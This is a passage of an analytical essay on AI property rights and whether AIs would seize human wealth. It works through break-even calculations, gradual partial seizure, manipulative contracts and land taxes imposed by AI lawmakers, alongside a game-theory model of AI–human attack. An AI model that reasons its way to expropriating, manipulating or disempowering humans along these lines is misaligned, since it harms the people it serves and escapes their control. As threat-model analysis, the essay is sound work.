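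Filan also asked why people eat pigs if they have reason to set a good example for stronger beings. Assadi said that pigs don't respect anyone's rights, that few people have thought about how future AIs might treat them, and that AIs will know from the start that others will succeed them. Filan replied that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than elsewhere, but are still a minority. This is weak evidence that fear of a stronger successor doesn't change behaviour much.

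So Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs of different abilities, none of them dominant, that can't coordinate perfectly and have built up wealth within human institutions. He expects a long period of cooperation because AI abilities are uneven. When he wrote, the same models that solved olympiad mathematics had trouble booking a flight. Models have improved quickly since then, so this period may be shorter than he expects.

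### How much damage would deter a seizure

Assadi says that his argument works only if switching to another rule would cost AIs more than they would gain, but he doesn't estimate either amount. The break-even point is easy to calculate. Suppose humans receive a fraction *h* of output, all from property, and the AIs that seize it already receive a fraction *c*. The property earns as much in their hands as it did before. If the loss of trust permanently lowers total output by a fraction *d*, the takers end up with (*c* + *h*)(1 − *d*). They gain if

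*d < h / (c + h)*

If humans have 1% and all AIs act together, *c* is 99% and the limit is 1%. The AIs then gain from seizure only if the damage to trust reduces output by less than 1%.

| Human share of output | Takers' share beforehand | Loss of output that makes seizure unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% (all AIs) | more than 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% (all AIs) | more than 1% |
| 1% | 10% | more than 9% |
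| 1% | 1% | more than 50% |
| 10% | 90% (all AIs) | more than 10% |
| 50% | 50% (all AIs) | more than 50% |

A small human share is therefore much safer from seizure than a large one, because AIs would gain less by taking it. If humans still received half of all output, AIs could double their income by seizing that half, and would still gain even if doing so cut output by 40%.

The table also shows why a small group of AIs would be harder to deter than all of them together. A group with 1% of output would double its income by taking a human share of the same size, while other AIs would bear most of the damage. Similarly, Amin and his soldiers lost little when Uganda's economy suffered.

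If the law could single out humans without alarming anyone else, *d* would be zero, and any human share would be worth taking unless seizing it cost more than the share itself. AIs might also be unsure how others would react. Suppose a general loss of trust would reduce output by 20%, but there is only a 2% chance that other AIs would treat the seizure as a precedent. The expected loss is then 0.4% of output, which is too small to deter AIs from seizing a 1% share. The chance would have to be above 5% to deter them.

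The loss might also be temporary. If the takers discount the future at 5% a year, net of growth, a three-year slump would have to cut output by about 7% to outweigh a permanent gain of 1% of output.

Uganda's expulsion of its Asians gives a rough idea of the damage. They had received perhaps a fifth of national income, and output fell by about 5% in the three years after they were expelled. If the remaining Ugandans received all of the new output, their income as a group rose from about 80% of the old total to about 95% of it. The comparison isn't exact, because Amin's misrule caused part of the decline, but it suggests that damage to the economy doesn't always deter people from taking a large share.

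A fairly mild reaction from weaker AIs could protect a small human share. Filan imagined an economy in which the strongest AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do nothing. Assadi thought that if humans lost everything, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages. If the weaker AIs received 40% of output and demanded a 3% raise, the strongest AIs would lose 1.2% of output, more than they could gain by taking a 1% share from humans. Filan objected that the strongest AIs could also rob the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the stolen computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that an efficient economy would always need small, cheap models for simple work.

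AIs might also do better by taking only part of what humans own. Suppose humans own a 1% share of output, and taking a fraction *x* of it causes damage of 5% of output times *x*². Taking everything would gain the AIs 1% of output and cost them 5%. Taking a tenth, the most profitable amount, would gain them 0.1% and cost them 0.05%. If they recalculated the most profitable amount every year and took it, humans would lose half their share in about ten years and nine tenths of it in about ninety.

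### Whether anyone would defend a weak owner

Filan worried that one AI robbing humans could start a chain reaction, because the others would then see less reason not to join in. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning", but said on AXRP that AIs might police each other to protect the system. States have sometimes policed each other in this way to protect weak neighbours.

Kuwait is the most encouraging example. In 1990 it had about two million people, most of them foreigners, and produced roughly a tenth of 1% of world output, largely from oil. Many of its citizens lived on oil income, directly or through government jobs. On 2 August a far larger Iraqi army invaded and took control of the country within about two days. Within a week Iraq announced that it had annexed Kuwait.

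The UN Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day of the invasion and soon imposed a trade embargo. Western governments froze Kuwait's foreign investments, worth perhaps $100 billion, so that Iraq couldn't claim them. A US-led coalition of more than thirty countries began bombing Iraqi forces in January 1991 and had driven them out by the end of February. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, roughly two and a half times Kuwait's yearly output before the invasion. Allies paid back most of this, including about $16 billion from Kuwait. The coalition then held some of the world's richest oilfields, many of them on fire, and returned them to the Kuwaiti government.

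This supports Assadi, because powerful countries fought for weak owners whose work they didn't need and then didn't keep the property. But they had strong reasons of their own to fight. The price of oil roughly doubled in the months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. With Kuwait, Iraq controlled about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and its army stood on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had even more.

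International law protected East Timor on paper just as it protected Kuwait, but no country sent troops when Indonesia invaded in December 1975. The Security Council told Indonesia to leave, yet the occupation lasted until 1999. Kuwait's neighbours and customers stood to lose from its conquest, whereas Australia found a way to profit from East Timor's by signing a treaty with Indonesia in 1989 to share the oil and gas under the sea between Australia and East Timor.

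If one group of AIs was about to become dangerously strong by taking human property, other AIs would have a reason to defend humans. If all the AIs could share the proceeds, they would have much less reason to object. Kuwait's frozen investments suggest that humans could make their property harder for any one group to take by holding it in many places, under the control of rival AIs.

### Peace through trade

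Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have the right to own property, make contracts, and sue people who harm them. Their proposal relies on trade to keep the peace, and its main aim is to prevent a catastrophic war, not to preserve a human share of output.

Salib and Goldstein begin with today's law, under which a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to defeat it before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. They give each outcome a pair of numbers that measure how much each side gets of what it wants.

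| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans are peaceful, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

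A law that only protected AIs from deletion might not help. Salib and Goldstein consider a case in which humans still exploit AIs under such a law, but AIs' lives are bearable enough that they obey. AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of the total satisfies both sides. AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone, which together exceed 3,999. AIs would also know that humans could repeal the law.

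Contracts change the payoffs because trade creates new value. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, whoever goes first risks getting nothing, so neither side trades. If courts enforce the deal, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought, and more trade is still to come. Each side then does best to keep the peace as long as it expects the other to do the same. Both sides might still attack if each expects the other to, but Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help both expect peace.

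They leave out discounting and say that including it would only mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total can't exceed 3,000, however long the trade lasts. For the total to reach 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% per exchange, which is about 20% a year for daily exchanges and 3% for weekly ones.

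A bigger problem for human owners is that trade requires both sides to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their scheme will no longer protect people if human labour loses its value. Humans could sell resources to AIs, but only until AIs had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will last, which depends on what AIs are short of. If AIs are short of computer chips, they might pay people to maintain servers, since people don't need chips to live. But if they are short of energy, they would do better to take the energy that keeps people alive.

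Even if some human work survived, it might not be worth enough to deter AIs from seizing human property. In the earlier example with 4 trillion machine workers, human labour was worth 0.07% of output. AIs that seized property worth 1% of output would gain about fourteen times as much as they lost, even if no human ever worked for them again. Full automation would therefore remove most of the protection in Salib and Goldstein's model, but Assadi's argument would still apply.

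One piece of evidence they cite fits his argument better than theirs. In an experiment, Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The participants had a financial stake in stability without working for the other side, and AIs and humans who held shares in the same companies would have one too.

### If AIs come to own nearly everything

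Mowshowitz thinks humans would lose whether or not AIs had property rights. Without those rights, AIs would find it hard to do business, and the property system might stop working. If AIs could own property, they would earn the best returns and end up with all the capital, even if nobody broke the law.

Assadi doesn't dispute this. He told AXRP that AIs will probably control most property whatever humans do, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. He thinks this gives humans no reason to start a war. His proposal is meant to pass the political test even if it fails the economic one.

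The human share of wealth could fall quickly even if everyone saved equally. Suppose AI wages make up 60% of output and property income 40%, and humans start with all the capital but earn no wages. If everyone saves the same fraction of their income, human wealth grows at only 40% of the rate of total wealth. When total wealth grows by 10% a year, the wealth-share formula gives a gap of 6 percentage points a year, all of it due to AI wages. The human share then halves in under 12 years and falls to 1% in 77.

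Assadi mentions a compromise that could stop the decline. Companies would have little reason to build AIs that kept all their wages, so the law might give the company that creates an AI a stake in its earnings. Suppose humans own these companies and receive a tenth of all AI wages. If humans and AIs save the same fraction of their income, the human share of wealth stops falling at 10%, because humans then receive a tenth of both wages and property income and so accumulate a tenth of all new wealth. A permanent claim to 1% of AI wages would likewise hold the human share at 1%. If AIs saved everything and humans saved only half their income, a claim to a tenth of AI wages would still give humans about 7.6% of output.

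This claim seems more promising than the rest of the proposal as a way for humans to keep a lasting share, but it would have to cover AIs that other AIs design, or it would disappear within a few generations of models. It would also bring in little if hardware came to earn nearly all income, as Growiec and colleagues expect. AIs might also come to see it as a tax for having been created.

Assadi would rather rely on companies to train AIs that choose to give their wages back. He thinks property rights would strengthen the incentive to do this well, because a company that failed would lose its investment. Filan objected that if people can make AIs do that, they hardly need property rights for protection. Assadi replied that such training might work for the first AIs, but their successors' values would drift, and by then humans would need property law to protect them.

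He would put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or slavery at about 5% to 10% if the world followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if it didn't. These are not estimates of the chance that humans would lose their property. He also expects future wars and revolutions in which some people are robbed.

### Losing property under the law

Some critics think the whole discussion relies too heavily on human law. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who compares a human claim to own a superintelligent AI to waving a note written in crayon at the sea. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that if the human share of capital and of useful force both go to zero, humans' threats will stop working and they will lose control of the state.

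Ownership of a house or a share is usually an entry in a register that a government or a company keeps. The entry is worth something because officials will act on it, and AIs would eventually do the officials' jobs. AIs might also respect property among themselves without including humans, just as people respect each other's boundaries but ignore the ones that dogs mark on trees. Assadi replies that humans, unlike dogs, can understand a contract. That means AIs could include humans, but they would still need a reason to do it.

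AIs might be able to take humans' property without breaking any rules. An AI that understood people much better than they understood themselves could persuade them to sign it away in contracts that any court would uphold. Parents can persuade a five-year-old to give up almost anything, which is one reason the law doesn't let young children sell property. Humans might need similar protection from AIs, and would then own things they weren't allowed to sell.

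AIs that controlled the legislature could also take humans' income through taxes. Suppose land earns 5% of output, and humans own a fifth of it and nothing else, so their share is 1%. A new law takes 90% of all rent from every landowner, human or AI, and divides the money equally among all registered minds, of which one in a thousand is human. Humans pay 0.9% of output and get back 0.0045%, so their share falls to about 0.1%. A tax like this, with the same rate for everybody, isn't expropriation as defined earlier, but it would leave humans almost as badly off.

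A tax on what land could earn would be even harder on the people who live there. If a family's plot could earn $200,000 a year as a site for solar panels and servers, a 50% tax would cost the owner $100,000 a year. An AI running servers there could easily pay this, but a family using the plot for a house and garden would have to sell. A tax on matter or energy could have the same effect, since a human body and everything it needs might use far more of both than an AI doing the same amount of thinking.

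Salib and Goldstein discuss the opposite danger, that humans might tax AIs until their rights were worthless. They note that most governments don't do this to foreign companies and residents, even though neither can vote, because ruinous taxes would destroy the gains from dealing with them. Human rentiers would not have this protection, because AIs would lose little if they stopped dealing with humans, and humans couldn't move their property abroad if AIs governed everywhere.

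Other AIs would give humans some protection. In the land tax example, AIs own four fifths of the land and pay four fifths of the tax, so the largest AI landowners would oppose it. A tax that fell only on humans would have fewer opponents, but it would obviously single out one group of owners. Humans would be harder to target if they held the same mix of property as AIs, because a tax at a single rate would then take the same fraction from both, though AI lawmakers could still decide who received the money.
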